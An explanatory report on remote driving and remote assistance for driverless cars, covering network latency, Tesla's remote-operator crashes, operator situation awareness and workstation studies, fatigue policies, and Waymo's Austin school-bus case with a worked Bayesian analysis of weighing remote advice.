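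### Reducing the delay and its effects

The Luxembourg measurements suggest that a developer with a similar car should improve the car's hardware before the network. Moving from 4G to 5G saved 18 ms, or about 3% of the loop's total delay. A network with no delay would still have left about 475 ms. Halving the steering delay would save around 135 ms. These priorities could change for an operations centre on another continent, or for a car with a faster camera and steering.

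Driving more slowly is the simplest remedy because it proportionally reduces the distance the car travels during the delay. The energy of an impact falls with the square of the speed, so a car at 3 mph has a ninth of the energy it has at 9 mph. In a tight gap, however, travelling even a few centimetres during the delay may be too much.

A predictive display helps a remote driver compensate for the delay in the video. A computer uses the car's speed and the commands already sent to estimate where the car is now, or where it will be when the next command takes effect. It draws that position over the video, for example as an outline of the car, and the driver steers the outline. She can see roughly what her steering will do without waiting for the video, so she is less likely to overcorrect. The display predicts only the position of her own car, so it cannot show a pedestrian who stepped off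 the kerb after the camera took the picture. The prediction also becomes less accurate if the delay keeps changing.

Shared control can protect that pedestrian because the software that checks the remote driver's commands runs in the car and does not depend on the network. The car can brake without waiting for the driver to see the pedestrian. Shared control is less useful when the car needs help because its software has misjudged an object. Software that mistakes a shadow for a wall would also stop the remote driver unless she could override it, and allowing her to do so would weaken the protection against real obstacles.

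When the operator sends a trajectory instead of steering commands, the car's steering controller makes the fast corrections needed to follow it. At 10 mph, a 10 m trajectory lasts about 2.2 seconds, so a new one can arrive half a second late without affecting the car's motion. The operator's delay no longer makes the car swing from side to side across the path. However, her knowledge of the scene still goes out of date, and with a longer trajectory, the street has more time to change before she can revise the trajectory.

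### Why advice tolerates more delay

Network delay matters even less in remote assistance, because the car does all the steering and braking. If an assistant takes five seconds to answer, an extra 100 ms of network delay increases the response time by 2%. In five seconds, a pedestrian at normal walking pace covers about 7 m, enough to cross two traffic lanes, and an approaching car at 30 mph covers 67 m. In the extra 100 ms, the pedestrian covers only another 14 cm.

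For advice, the total response time matters far more than the speed of the connection, and the car has to check each answer against current street conditions when it arrives. Zoox made this argument to Markey, writing that even if a tactician's picture or sound is out of date, its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk".

Markey had asked all seven companies about latency. The figures below come from their letters and from later correspondence with his staff.

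| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad | – |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to assistant, 80 ms back | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora | – | – |
| Tesla | – | – |

These figures are not good enough to rank the companies. Each company measured its own delay, and Waymo's figures are medians, while the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey describes the companies' figures as averages. It is also unclear whether each company timed a video image or a short message. A company that timed a short message would look faster than one that timed video, even on the same network. Motional's delays in the two directions differ nearly fourfold, perhaps because the car sends video while the assistant sends only a brief instruction.

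Waymo told Markey that physical distance matters much less than network distance, noting that its two American centres have the same latency although they are more than 1,000 miles apart. The Senate report objects that the company's overseas latency is two-thirds higher. Both observations are correct. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so a signal takes at least 55 ms to cover the roughly 11,000 km between San Francisco and Manila. Distance alone therefore explains roughly half of the extra 100 ms, and the network route probably explains the rest. Over a round trip, the overseas assistants are about 200 ms slower. That delay would matter a great deal in remote driving, but it is a small part of the assistants' response time, which Waymo puts at "a matter of seconds".

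If a car depended on remote advice to avoid a crash, cutting its latency from 500 to 100 ms would not make it safe. A person who needs several seconds to look, think and answer could not prevent an imminent collision even over a perfect connection. Waymo states that the ADS handles collision avoidance and that its requests for advice are not designed for that purpose. The office of Senator Edward J. Markey, however, argues that every millisecond can count when a car in a dangerous situation needs guidance, and suggests that May Mobility's worst-case latency may be too slow.

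The Senate report also notes that no research or federal standard has identified a latency at which remote assistance becomes dangerous, so each company in effect sets its own limit. A more useful standard would limit the age of the information behind an answer, measured from when the camera records the scene to when the car acts. This would include the time spent waiting and thinking, which makes up most of the delay and which a limit on latency alone would miss. The limit could be stricter for a gap in oncoming traffic than for a road closure that will last all day.

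### Tesla's remote driving and its crashes

Tesla told Markey that it uses remote driving as a last resort, to avoid waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach the car. Staff can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Elsewhere in the letter, Tesla writes that the car must be stationary before staff can take direct control, which is a stricter rule. The system also limits acceleration, and it checks the connection quality and the car's condition before accepting commands. Tesla gave no test results for these limits.

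Companies that operate automated vehicles in the United States must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Until May 2026, Tesla had the agency black out the written accounts of its robotaxi crashes as confidential. The unredacted accounts show that remote staff were driving in some of those crashes. In July, Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) counted three such crashes. In the autumn, UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* reported that Electrek's count had risen to five.

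| Date | Place | What the car hit | Speed | Distance covered in 500 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | A metal fence, after mounting the kerb | 8 mph | 1.8 m |
| January 2026 | Austin | A temporary construction barricade | 9 mph | 2.0 m |
| May 2026 | Houston | A tree stump on a grassy slope | 2 mph | 45 cm |
| August 2026 | Dallas | A parked SUV, beside a concrete mixer | 0.4 mph | 9 cm |
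| August 2026 | Austin | A dumpster in an alley | 1 mph | 22 cm |

The last column is an illustration that borrows the Luxembourg car's delay, because Tesla has not published its own.

*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, also found five remote-driving crashes among 43 robotaxi crashes that Tesla had reported since July 2025. In two of the five reports, Tesla mentioned a remote operator only in the written account and not in the field for the type of driver, so a search of the database by that field alone would find three crashes. The missing markings fit Electrek's observation that the Houston report was the first to mark a remote operator in that field.

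All five crashes happened within the 10 mph limit, and the damage appears slight. The Houston and August reports list only property damage. According to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, the first two cars carried a safety monitor but no passengers. According to Particle.news' *Unredacted NHTSA Reports Show Tesla Robotaxi Crashes Under Remote Control*, the monitor in the car that hit the fence reported minor injuries. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* also mentions minor injuries in a July 2025 crash.

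Delay might have contributed to the two faster crashes. In July 2025, the car would not move forward, and the remote driver accelerated, turned left and went over the kerb into the fence. At 8 mph, a car covers most of the width of a pavement in half a second, and a driver who was waiting for it to respond could easily have steered or accelerated too much. She could also have misjudged the space or pressed the pedal too hard, and the published accounts do not show which of these happened.

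Delay is a less convincing explanation for the slower crashes. Tesla described the Houston stump as hidden, and a driver who cannot see an obstacle will hit it even if the video arrives instantly. The Dallas car would have moved only about 9 cm in half a second. That distance could still matter in such a narrow space, but a poor view of the car's corners is at least as likely a cause. The accounts do not include the length of the delay or what the operator could see.

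It is also unclear what the car's own software was doing. Motorhead found that Tesla listed its automated system as "verified engaged" in all five reports, although the written accounts describe a person driving. If the software was monitoring for obstacles, it failed to prevent five collisions with fixed or parked objects. If the operator had switched that protection off, or Tesla's system does not offer it during remote driving, the crashes are better evidence about the design of the controls than about the drivers' skill.

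The crash reports cannot give a crash rate for remote driving, because Tesla does not disclose how many times staff took control. Five crashes would be a rate of 1% in 500 remote drives, but 0.01% in 50,000. Electrek treated the crashes as evidence of how badly remote driving goes, remarking that every remote intervention in a crash report had ended in a collision, but that is true of any database that contains only crashes. Without the total, the five crashes show only that low speed and a stationary start do not prevent every collision.

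Motorhead also found no remote driver at the controls in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, as expected, since both companies say their staff cannot drive the cars remotely. This does not show that their way of freeing a stuck car is safer, because a car that waits for an employee to arrive may block a road for much longer. In four of Tesla's five cases, the car had already stopped or could not continue by itself. Without remote driving, those four cars would probably have avoided the scrapes but stayed where they were until someone came to move them.

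## What a remote helper can see and understand

A remote helper can make mistakes even over a perfect connection, because her screen shows only part of the street. In Houston, for example, a Tesla employee hit a hidden tree stump. A remote assistant who only gives advice also depends on her screen, because she has to work out what is happening before she can respond to the car's request.

Researchers call this understanding "situation awareness". The most common definition comes from Mica Endsley, an American engineer who developed it with military pilots. Her model has three levels: perceiving what is in a scene, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next.

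### Three levels in an unfamiliar street

Suppose software connects an assistant without warning to a driverless taxi in a street she has never seen. The taxi has stopped because people are in the road. At the first level, she perceives about ten people, a parked van and a wet road. At the second, she notices the people are looking down at someone on the ground and understands that there has been an accident. At the third, she expects an ambulance and realises that the taxi should leave room for it.

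Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, use a similar crowd to show what a car may fail to recognise. A human driver might edge forward through people who are merely blocking the road, but not through people surrounding a casualty. A car could detect every person and still not distinguish the two situations. An assistant could also fail to distinguish them if the van hid the person on the ground.

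Their paper reviews earlier measurements of how long people take to understand a traffic scene. In one experiment, people needed 7 to 20 seconds of video to reproduce the positions of the vehicles on a three-lane road, and at least 20 seconds to judge the vehicles' relative speeds. In other studies, drivers took around 8 seconds to notice a developing hazard, and around 12 seconds to feel safe enough to take over driving in a simulator. People already sitting in a Level 3 car took over faster, in about 3 seconds on average in one road study, but they had some idea of their surroundings before they were asked to take over.

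These times do not translate directly into response times for remote assistance. An assistant can say whether a bag is empty without considering the speed of the traffic, but she has to judge that speed before approving a pass into the oncoming lane, and answering within a few seconds would leave her little time to do so. Waymo's average response time includes the easiest requests, so it does not show how long staff spend on the difficult ones.

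In Endsley's model, each level builds on the one below. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), in *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, found a less orderly process. They showed ten British drivers eight videos filmed from a car on real roads. When the drivers described after each video what was happening and what would happen next, they mixed understanding and prediction freely. An early guess about what will happen may therefore influence where an assistant looks. The study was small, though, and categorised the drivers' answers without scoring whether they were right.

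### What a remote assistant misses

A remote assistant can't feel the car brake, lean or climb as someone inside it can, and Mutzenich and colleagues warn that she may therefore misjudge its speed. This matters most in remote driving. When she is advising a stationary car, the lack of depth in the picture is a bigger problem. A person in the driver's seat who moves their head sees near objects shift more than distant ones, an effect called motion parallax. The picture from a fixed camera on a stationary car stays the same when the assistant moves her head, so she has to judge the width of a gap from a flat image.

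She also has less peripheral vision. A 24-inch monitor viewed from 60 cm away fills only about 50 degrees of her field of view. The cameras may cover the whole street, but a cyclist approaching from the side appears only as a small movement in one panel of the screen, and she could easily be looking at another. Any sound from the street is lower in quality and harder to hear over the noise of the operations centre.

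The assistant also doesn't know what happened in the minute before she joined. Mutzenich and colleagues describe her as someone who "drops in" to a scene, whereas a driver builds an understanding of it continuously. A passenger may have seen the van's driver walk into a restaurant, but the assistant sees only a van with its hazard lights on and cannot tell whether it has been there for ten seconds or ten minutes.

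Not being in the car may also change a remote assistant's attitude. Remote operators are in no personal danger, and some have said that the work feels like a game. But a remote assistant also has advantages over a driver. She can look in several directions at once, use sensors that work in the dark, and receive reports from other cars in the fleet.

### The assistant's screen

Camera views are the main part of most workstations. They are easy to interpret, but glare and darkness degrade them, and joining images from several cameras can distort objects at the edges. In a Swedish project, 15 people monitored ten automated trucks and helped with five incidents. They later said they had needed a full view around the vehicle.

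Letting the assistant turn the cameras helps her examine something unusual, but she may then forget which way they are pointing. At a robot rescue competition in 2002, an operator turned his robot's camera 90 degrees to the left to look at something and forgot to turn it back. He thought he was looking straight ahead, and he drove the robot into the crowd.

A second part of the display shows the objects the ADS has detected, usually as boxes or shapes. The assistant can use it to find out why the car has stopped. A map shows where the car is and where it is going, which is hard to tell from video of an unfamiliar street. In earlier research on robots, maps helped operators know where the robot was, while video helped them understand its surroundings, so Mutzenich and colleagues recommend showing both. A map may be out of date, particularly at new roadworks.

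The car's planned path appears as a line on the map or video. An assistant who has to approve a plan needs to see this line, and it should show the whole manoeuvre. If the line ends beside the van, she cannot judge whether the car has space to return to its lane.

A replay can show remote staff some of what happened before they connected. One supplier of remote-operation software gives staff recordings of the few minutes before a request for help. Watching 20 seconds of a recording at normal speed delays the response by 20 seconds. That delay may be worthwhile when staff need to work out whether a van is parked or waiting, but not when the car has mistaken a shadow for an object.

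With sound from outside the car, a remote helper can hear a siren before the ambulance comes into view. Sound also gives clues about speed, as Mutzenich and colleagues found when testing their driving videos. They then removed the soundtrack because some participants might not have had their speakers on, so their results apply to what people understand from silent video.

Each addition gives the assistant more to process. In tests of a German workstation with six monitors and a touchscreen, some participants found the amount of information overwhelming. A request that states why the car needs help can reduce the need to search the screen. In field trials of semi-autonomous vehicles on several types of terrain, operators needed about 29 seconds to understand the scene when the vehicle reported that its plan had failed, and 162 seconds when it could not identify the cause. The message probably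 accounts for only part of the difference, because problems that a vehicle cannot identify are likely to be harder for people too.

### Video or the car's interpretation

In one scenario that German researchers have used to test a workstation, a car stops because it mistakes a puddle reflecting the surrounding buildings for an obstacle. An assistant who sees only video sees an empty wet street and may not know why the car needs help. If the screen also shows a box around the puddle, the assistant can easily see the car's error.

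The same box could mislead her in poor light. In a British trial, an automated car mistook a cloud of exhaust smoke for a solid object. On a display showing only the car's detections, the smoke would look solid, and an assistant would have good reason to tell the car to wait or go around it. Objects the car fails to detect are a greater danger, because they would not appear on such a display and she could notice them only on video.

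Shi and colleagues point out that software at the workstation may also modify sensor data, including video, before the monitor displays it. Designers often have a good reason for this. In a recent field experiment, for example, researchers removed laser measurements of the ground to make the picture less cluttered. The filter allowed for ground points up to 20 cm high, so it might also have removed a kerb or a low stump.

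An assistant therefore needs both the video and the car's interpretation, and must be able to tell them apart. A workstation could show the video first and add the boxes when she presses a key. This would let her form her own impression before seeing the car's, though it would take a second or two longer. Marking doubtful detections would also help, so that a box around smoke looks different from a box around a lorry.

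### Tests of displays and workstations

Kuczma, Tadeja and Nowicki (2026), in *Revisiting Direct Control*, ran that field experiment with a real car-sized vehicle in a car park. Eighteen people, mostly students, drove it remotely around a course about 40 m long. They had to park, make a tight turn, steer around obstacles and stop at a line. Each person drove the course three times, with a different display each time:

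- video from front and side cameras
- a view from above built from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light
- front video next to a LiDAR view from above

All three displays also showed where the vehicle would go at its current steering angle. After each lap, participants filled in standard questionnaires on usability and workload.

| Average result | Cameras | LiDAR | Video and LiDAR |
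|---|---|---|---|
| Usability (0–100, higher is better) | 64.7 | 51.1 | 77.9 |
| Workload (0–100, lower is better) | 42.7 | 48.0 | 34.6 |
| Time per lap | 149 s | 168 s | 144 s |
| Collisions per lap | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Distance from the stop line | 45 cm | 28 cm | 27 cm |

The combined display was significantly better than LiDAR alone on usability, workload and time. The only significant improvement Kuczma and colleagues report over the cameras is in usability. They conclude that the combined display maximises safety margins, but the number of collisions did not differ significantly between displays and was slightly higher with the combined display than with the cameras. The added video may not explain the whole improvement over LiDAR alone, because the LiDAR view was angled straight down from 11 m in the combined display, but forward and down from 7 m in the LiDAR-only display.

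The result also conflicts with an earlier online study by Boker and Lanir, in which 150 people watched driving scenes without controlling a vehicle. A bird's-eye view sometimes made important details harder for them to notice. A view from above helps with steering between cones because it shows the distances. A remote assistant does not steer and may need to recognise a police officer's gesture, so her task is in some ways closer to that of Boker and Lanir's observers than to that of the drivers in the car park.

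Experiments with real vehicles are rare. Kuczma and colleagues list eight earlier studies that used them, and only three of these report how many people took part, eight in each case. Most research on remote assistance, including the two workstation studies below, uses simulators.

Schrank, Walocha and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance*, tested a workstation at the German Aerospace Center. Their 34 participants had the engineering qualifications that German law requires of a technical supervisor. Each participant dealt with the puddle, a blocked lane and a change of route. To imitate the load of other duties, the researchers sometimes added a memory task in which participants compared each new item with the previous one or the one before that.

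The researchers measured how long participants took to accept a request after it appeared and how long they then took to solve it, and collected ratings of workload and situation awareness. They concluded that participants understood the scenes well enough and resolved them quickly, even with the memory task. This is encouraging for routine problems, but all the participants used the same workstation, so the experiment could not show which parts of the display helped. The times also have to be considered alongside the quality of the answers, because a person who immediately approves a bad plan is fast on both measures.

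In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of guiding cars through simulated roadworks: choosing a path that the software offered, placing waypoints, and drawing a trajectory with the mouse. Each of the 23 participants handled one to four requests at once and had 120 seconds to finish them all. They preferred choosing a path and rated it the most usable, although they were less satisfied with it. They resolved the fewest requests when drawing trajectories. They could handle several requests at once, but they performed worse when they did.

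Workload probably explains part of this result. At the starting zoom level, a participant needed at least ten inputs per car to draw trajectories but only three to choose paths. With four cars, that is one input every 3 seconds for trajectories and one every 10 seconds for paths. Anyone drawing trajectories at that rate has little time to look at the traffic. The simulator had no network delay, so all three methods were tested under better conditions than in a real operations centre.

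None of these results came from experienced remote assistants. Schrank and colleagues' participants were aged 23 to 31, and those in the car park averaged 24. According to *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, experienced, middle-aged drivers have better situation awareness than younger and older ones. Trained staff may therefore do better, but they also work for hours at a time, whereas Colley and colleagues' sessions took about 80 minutes.

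### Questions that invite a yes

A request can read "Is the oncoming lane clear?" or "Approve pass on the left?" Both concern the same manoeuvre, but the second proposes an answer. Motional and May Mobility use requests for approval. Asking for approval saves time and ensures the car can carry out the answer. It may also lead a busy assistant to look for confirmation that the plan is safe and overlook a reason to refuse it. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it enough.

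The experiments above support only part of this argument. Colley and colleagues found that participants performed worse with more simultaneous requests when the total time stayed the same. They had 120 seconds for a single request, or an average of 30 seconds each for four. But they were planning routes, not answering yes-or-no questions. None of the experiments compared neutral questions with leading ones, or counted how often people approved a deliberately wrong plan. The claim that leading questions make remote assistants agree too quickly is therefore a plausible inference.

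Performance targets could add to the pressure. Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter that it measures its agents by correctness and handling time. Motional also measures how long its staff take to connect and resolve a request. If a car's proposed plan is right 98 times out of 100, an assistant who approved every plan without looking would be very fast and 98% correct. A careful colleague might catch both bad plans and still score worse on handling time.

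Repetition could have a similar effect. During a power cut, an assistant may receive one request after another about dark traffic lights, and if "go" was right for the first 20, she may look less closely at the next. A company could test for this by mixing in recorded scenes where the right answer is "no". Waymo already uses recordings of real events in training, so it has suitable material. Asking the assistant to mark the nearest oncoming car on the video would also make it harder to answer without looking.

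### Breaks, distraction and mistakes

Markey also asked the companies how they manage fatigue, distraction and errors. Four of them gave details of their working hours.

| Company | Shift | Breaks | After a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 8¼ hours, including breaks | 10 minutes for every 75 minutes worked, plus a 30-minute lunch | Practice in a simulation of the event and individual counselling; dismissal in serious or repeated cases |
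| Aurora | 12 hours, day or night | Lunch and additional breaks, away from the workstation | An investigation that may lead to changes in tools or procedures |
| Waymo | 9 hours in its examples | Agents can log out when tired | Immediate loss of certification, then retraining |
| Tesla | 7.5 hours of active work | Two of 15 minutes, plus a 30-minute lunch | Removal from duty for coaching if an audit finds a gap in knowledge |

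May Mobility has the most specific rule on breaks, giving staff 80 minutes per shift. Its managers also check whether staff are fit to work before they start. Interiano says Aurora's specialists alternate between three and four working days a week, averaging 42 hours. That weekly total is not unusually long, but tired people are likely to make mistakes in the last hours of a 12-hour night shift. Aurora trains its staff to manage fatigue, offers them time off for it, and promises not to punish anyone who reports it.

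Waymo lets agents take a break when they need one, and its software passes their work to someone else. This suits short tasks, but it relies on people noticing their own fatigue. Long queues, like the one during the San Francisco blackout, may also make it harder to take a break. Zoox monitors how busy its staff are and can add people or reduce the number of available robotaxis, which lowers the workload without anyone having to ask for a break.

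A person with too little to do on a quiet shift may lose concentration, a problem that also affects supervisors who watch a car continuously. In 2016, a German rail controller was playing a game on his phone when two trains collided near Bad Aibling, killing twelve people. Waymo bans personal devices from its operations floor, and May Mobility keeps phones out of reach and blocks general web browsing. Aurora also limits irrelevant conversation. Tesla uses software to detect inattention.

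Waymo's rule of withdrawing an agent's certification after a mistake prevents her from repeating it the same day, and the retraining may correct a misunderstanding. But if the display was misleading or the question was badly worded, the next agent could make the same mistake. Aurora investigates how an error occurred and may change the tool. Waymo's rule could also make agents reluctant to admit doubts about an answer they have already sent, but the company does not depend on agents to report their own errors because it logs every interaction and checks a sample.

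None of the four companies told Markey how often its staff gave wrong answers, or whether errors became more common late in a shift. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether a break every 75 minutes prevents more mistakes than breaks on request. The companies could find out from their own logs by comparing error rates for similar requests just after a break and an hour later.

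## Wrong advice and whether the car can refuse it

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus, sent a remote assistant a question about it, received a wrong answer and drove past the bus. This is the best-documented case of a driverless car acting on bad advice, because the bus carried its own cameras and a federal agency is investigating. It also tests most developers' promise that their cars refuse unsafe advice.

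### The school bus in Austin

The agency is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes but does not regulate. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the westbound bus was stopped in the right-hand lane at about 7:55 am to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing, and it had extended its two stop arms, the folding stop signs on the driver's side. The road has no central divider, so Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop.

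The empty Waymo car, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. Three vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth vehicle passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it did the same. There was no crash.

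The NTSB has not published what the agent saw. The first three vehicles drove between the car and the bus, so they may have briefly hidden the stop arms from the car's cameras. The passing traffic may also have led the agent to think the signals were off. The prompt asked about both the type of bus and its signals, so we can't tell from the "No" which one the agent misjudged. *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the passing vehicles prompted the car to ask, but the NTSB gives only the order of events.

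The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked whether the agent held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. Both questions are relevant to Waymo's two centres in the Philippines, where agents hold local licences and latency is higher, but this agent was in Michigan, so an overseas connection was not the cause. Ordinary network delay is also an unlikely cause, because the stop arms were still out when the car passed, after the answer had arrived.

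In September 2026, the NTSB still described its account as preliminary and had not determined a probable cause. The same investigation covers other Austin cases, including one on 14 January involving a bus on a special-needs route. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reported that the agency had added another case from 25 March. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* said the investigation would probably take 12 to 14 months, while Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected 12 to 24. A final report is therefore unlikely before 2027, and its recommendations will not be binding.

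Waymo's cars had also passed school buses without being given bad advice. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced a series of cases from autumn 2025 to a software release. The cars stopped or slowed for a bus, decided they might be blocking it or another priority vehicle, and moved off to get out of the way. Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour. It finished updating all 3,067 affected cars on 17 November 2025 and filed the recall in December.

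On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether that fix was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the regulator had identified happened after the update, although the total is not public. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. The inquiry, which is not a finding of a defect, will also examine what caused the later incidents. At least one of them, the January case, involved a remote assistant's answer.

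### A red light in San Francisco

An earlier case is less certain. In January 2024, a Waymo car waiting at a junction in San Francisco began to move while its light was red. According to Waymo's crash report (NHTSA, 2024), as the car entered the junction, it detected a moped approaching from the side and braked to a stop. The moped's rider also braked, fell on the wet road and slid to a halt in front of the car. The vehicles did not touch, and Waymo reported no injuries.

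The car's move on red is well documented. Commentators later attributed it to a remote assistant's mistake, but the assistant's part is not well documented. Waymo's report states that the ADS was engaged and does not mention an assistant. The report's data fields list the car as stopped, at 0 mph and with no driver or operator, so a search of those fields would not reveal the red light or any human involvement.

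### Why the companies say wrong advice cannot cause harm

In their letters to Markey, the companies argue that the ADS checks all advice and refuses any that is unsafe, so wrong advice cannot cause harm. Waymo applies the same reasoning to hackers, arguing that the car can also refuse unsafe guidance from an intruder.

The senator's office says all seven companies claim that their cars would refuse bad advice. Tesla's published letter describes a "safety envelope" that limits what staff can do, such as how fast they can drive the car, but it does not state that the car would refuse bad advice.

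The argument works well for paths. If an assistant draws a path through a cyclist, the car can compare that path with its own measurements. Waymo says it tests its system in every software release cycle to check that it performs as designed.

But Waymo's description of what it tests is narrower than the argument requires. Waymo says it designed the ADS to refuse unsafe "path suggestions". The agent in Austin supplied a fact rather than a path, and the car then planned its own way past the bus.

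### What the car can and cannot check

The car in Austin asked for help because it had not determined whether the signals were active. Unless its view improved while it waited, it had no better evidence when the answer arrived. A car's check on advice is therefore weakest when it most needs help, because a car that could recognise a wrong answer would probably not have needed to ask.

Some answers are easier for the car to check than others. If the car is almost certain of something but asks for confirmation anyway, it has good reason to distrust an answer that contradicts its belief. The car may also be able to settle the question itself later and disregard the advice, for example if a lorry that was blocking its view moves away.

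In Austin, the car could still check for people in its way. This is useful protection, but it does not replace the duty to stop, which exists because children may step out from where an approaching driver cannot see them. Waymo noted in its recall filing that its sensors "remained fully functional" while its cars passed the buses, but acknowledged that driving past may carry a higher risk of collision than staying stopped.

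A collision 11 days after the Austin case shows why, although it did not involve a school bus. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes how a Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph near a school in Santa Monica, California, when a nine-year-old girl got out of a car in a queue of oncoming traffic and crossed quickly in front of that car. The Waymo car braked but hit her. Waymo says its car detected her immediately and had slowed to under 6 mph before contact. That would have removed at least seven-eighths of the car's kinetic energy, and the girl reported only minor injuries. Even so, the car could not avoid a child who appeared so close in front of it.

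A collision check also does little to prevent crashes that happen when other people react to the car. In San Francisco, the car detected the moped and stopped in time, but the rider had to brake on a wet road and fell. If an assistant did tell the car to go, the advice contributed to a crash even though the car's collision avoidance worked.

### Weighing an answer before acting on it

The companies' best reply is that a car can limit the harm from a wrong answer even if it can't verify the answer. It can treat the answer as evidence and keep waiting if too much doubt remains. It can also ask a second person. Better perception can reduce how often it has to ask.

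A hypothetical example shows how this could work. Suppose a car's sensors give a 70% probability that a school bus has active signals, and a remote assistant answers such questions correctly 95% of the time, whether the signals are on or off. In 1,000 encounters of this kind, the signals would be active in 700 and off in 300. The assistant would wrongly answer "No" in 35 of the 700 and correctly answer "No" in 285 of the 300. Of the 320 "No" answers, 35 would be wrong, so the probability that the signals are active after one "No" is

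0.70 × 0.05 / (0.70 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.95) ≈ 0.11, or 11%.

Whether the car should go depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose wrongly passing the bus is 100 times worse than wrongly waiting. If *p* is the probability that the signals are active, the expected harm is 100*p* for passing and 1 − *p* for waiting. Passing is better only if *p* is below 1/101, or about 1%. At 11%, the car should still wait, even though the assistant is usually right and has said "No".

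A second "No" from an equally accurate and fully independent assistant lowers the probability to about 0.6%:

0.70 × 0.05² / (0.70 × 0.05² + 0.30 × 0.95²) ≈ 0.006.

This is below the limit, so the car may pass. In the table below, a penalty of 1 equals one needless wait. The next section explains the last row.

| Evidence | Probability that signals are active | Expected cost of passing | Expected cost of waiting | Better choice |
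|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors only | 70% | 70 | 0.3 | Wait |
| One "No" | 11% | 11 | 0.9 | Wait |
| Two independent "No" answers | 0.6% | 0.6 | 1.0 | Pass |
| Two "No" answers with partly shared errors | 6% | 6 | 0.9 | Wait |

For a single "No" to be enough, the assistant would have to be right about 99.6% of the time. With a 95% accurate assistant, the car's initial estimate of the chance that the signals are on would have to be below about 16%. A single answer can therefore settle the question when the car already leans towards "No", but it should not overturn a strong suspicion that the signals are on.

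The result also depends on how much worse wrongly passing is assumed to be than wrongly waiting. If it were 1,000 times worse, the limit would fall to about 0.1%, and even two independent "No" answers would not be enough. Such a ratio is easy to defend when wrongly passing could kill a child and wrongly waiting usually causes a delay of less than a minute.

It is not known how Waymo's software used the agent's answer in Austin. The software may have assigned a low probability to active signals from the start, or it may have treated the agent's "No" as final. In the second case, the car would have acted on the agent's error however strong its own evidence of active signals was.

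### Why two people are not always two opinions

The calculation for two assistants assumes that the second is no more likely to be wrong when the first is wrong. That assumption fails if both look at the same poor image. When glare has washed out the lights or a passing van hides the stop arm, both lack the same information and tend to make the same mistake. A second "No" would add much more if both assistants had seen a clear picture.

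Suppose that whenever the first assistant is wrong, the second has a 50% chance of making the same mistake instead of 5%. Each is still right 95% of the time overall. After two "No" answers, the probability that the signals are active is now about 6%, so the car should wait. Under this example's assumptions, the car should pass only if the second assistant would repeat the first one's error less than about 8% of the time, so even a modest overlap between their errors is enough to change the decision.

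The car and the assistant can also make the same error. The 95% figure has to apply to the kind of scene that left the car unsure, but an assistant who is right on 95% of all requests may do much worse on those scenes. If passing traffic lowers the car's confidence that the signals are active, and the assistant draws the same conclusion from the same traffic, the software would count one misleading clue twice.

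A second opinion would be more useful if it were based on different evidence. The second assistant could view another camera, or several seconds of video instead of a single image, which might be taken between flashes of a light. Each assistant should answer before seeing the other's answer. The second source could also be data rather than a person. Koopman mentions that online tracking software shows where school buses are, and suggests that Waymo could have used it to avoid them. The car could use this data to recognize that the large yellow vehicle ahead was on a school run, but not to tell whether its stop arms were out.

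### The price of waiting

A cautious default means the car waits unless the evidence for going is strong. Near a school bus the wait is short, because the bus soon folds in its stop arms and drives away, which also ends the car's uncertainty. At a traffic light that has lost power, the car could wait for hours.

The San Francisco blackout showed that even asking one person can take too long. Waymo said in a statement quoted in The Verge's *Waymo explains Saturday's self-driving shutdown in San Francisco* that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sending every confirmation request to two people would have roughly doubled the staff's work. Smith noted in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the cars appeared to stop in junctions and active traffic lanes. He has argued for years that the industry standard should set a minimum level of safety for the minimal risk condition, so that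 a car cannot meet it by stopping just anywhere.

When a request for help goes unanswered or the answer is doubtful, the right default depends on the question. A single rule would make the car too cautious in some places and not cautious enough in others. A car unsure about a bus's signals should stay where it is, while a car unsure about a dark traffic light may have to cross slowly. On a fast road, waiting in the lane may be more dangerous than either course.

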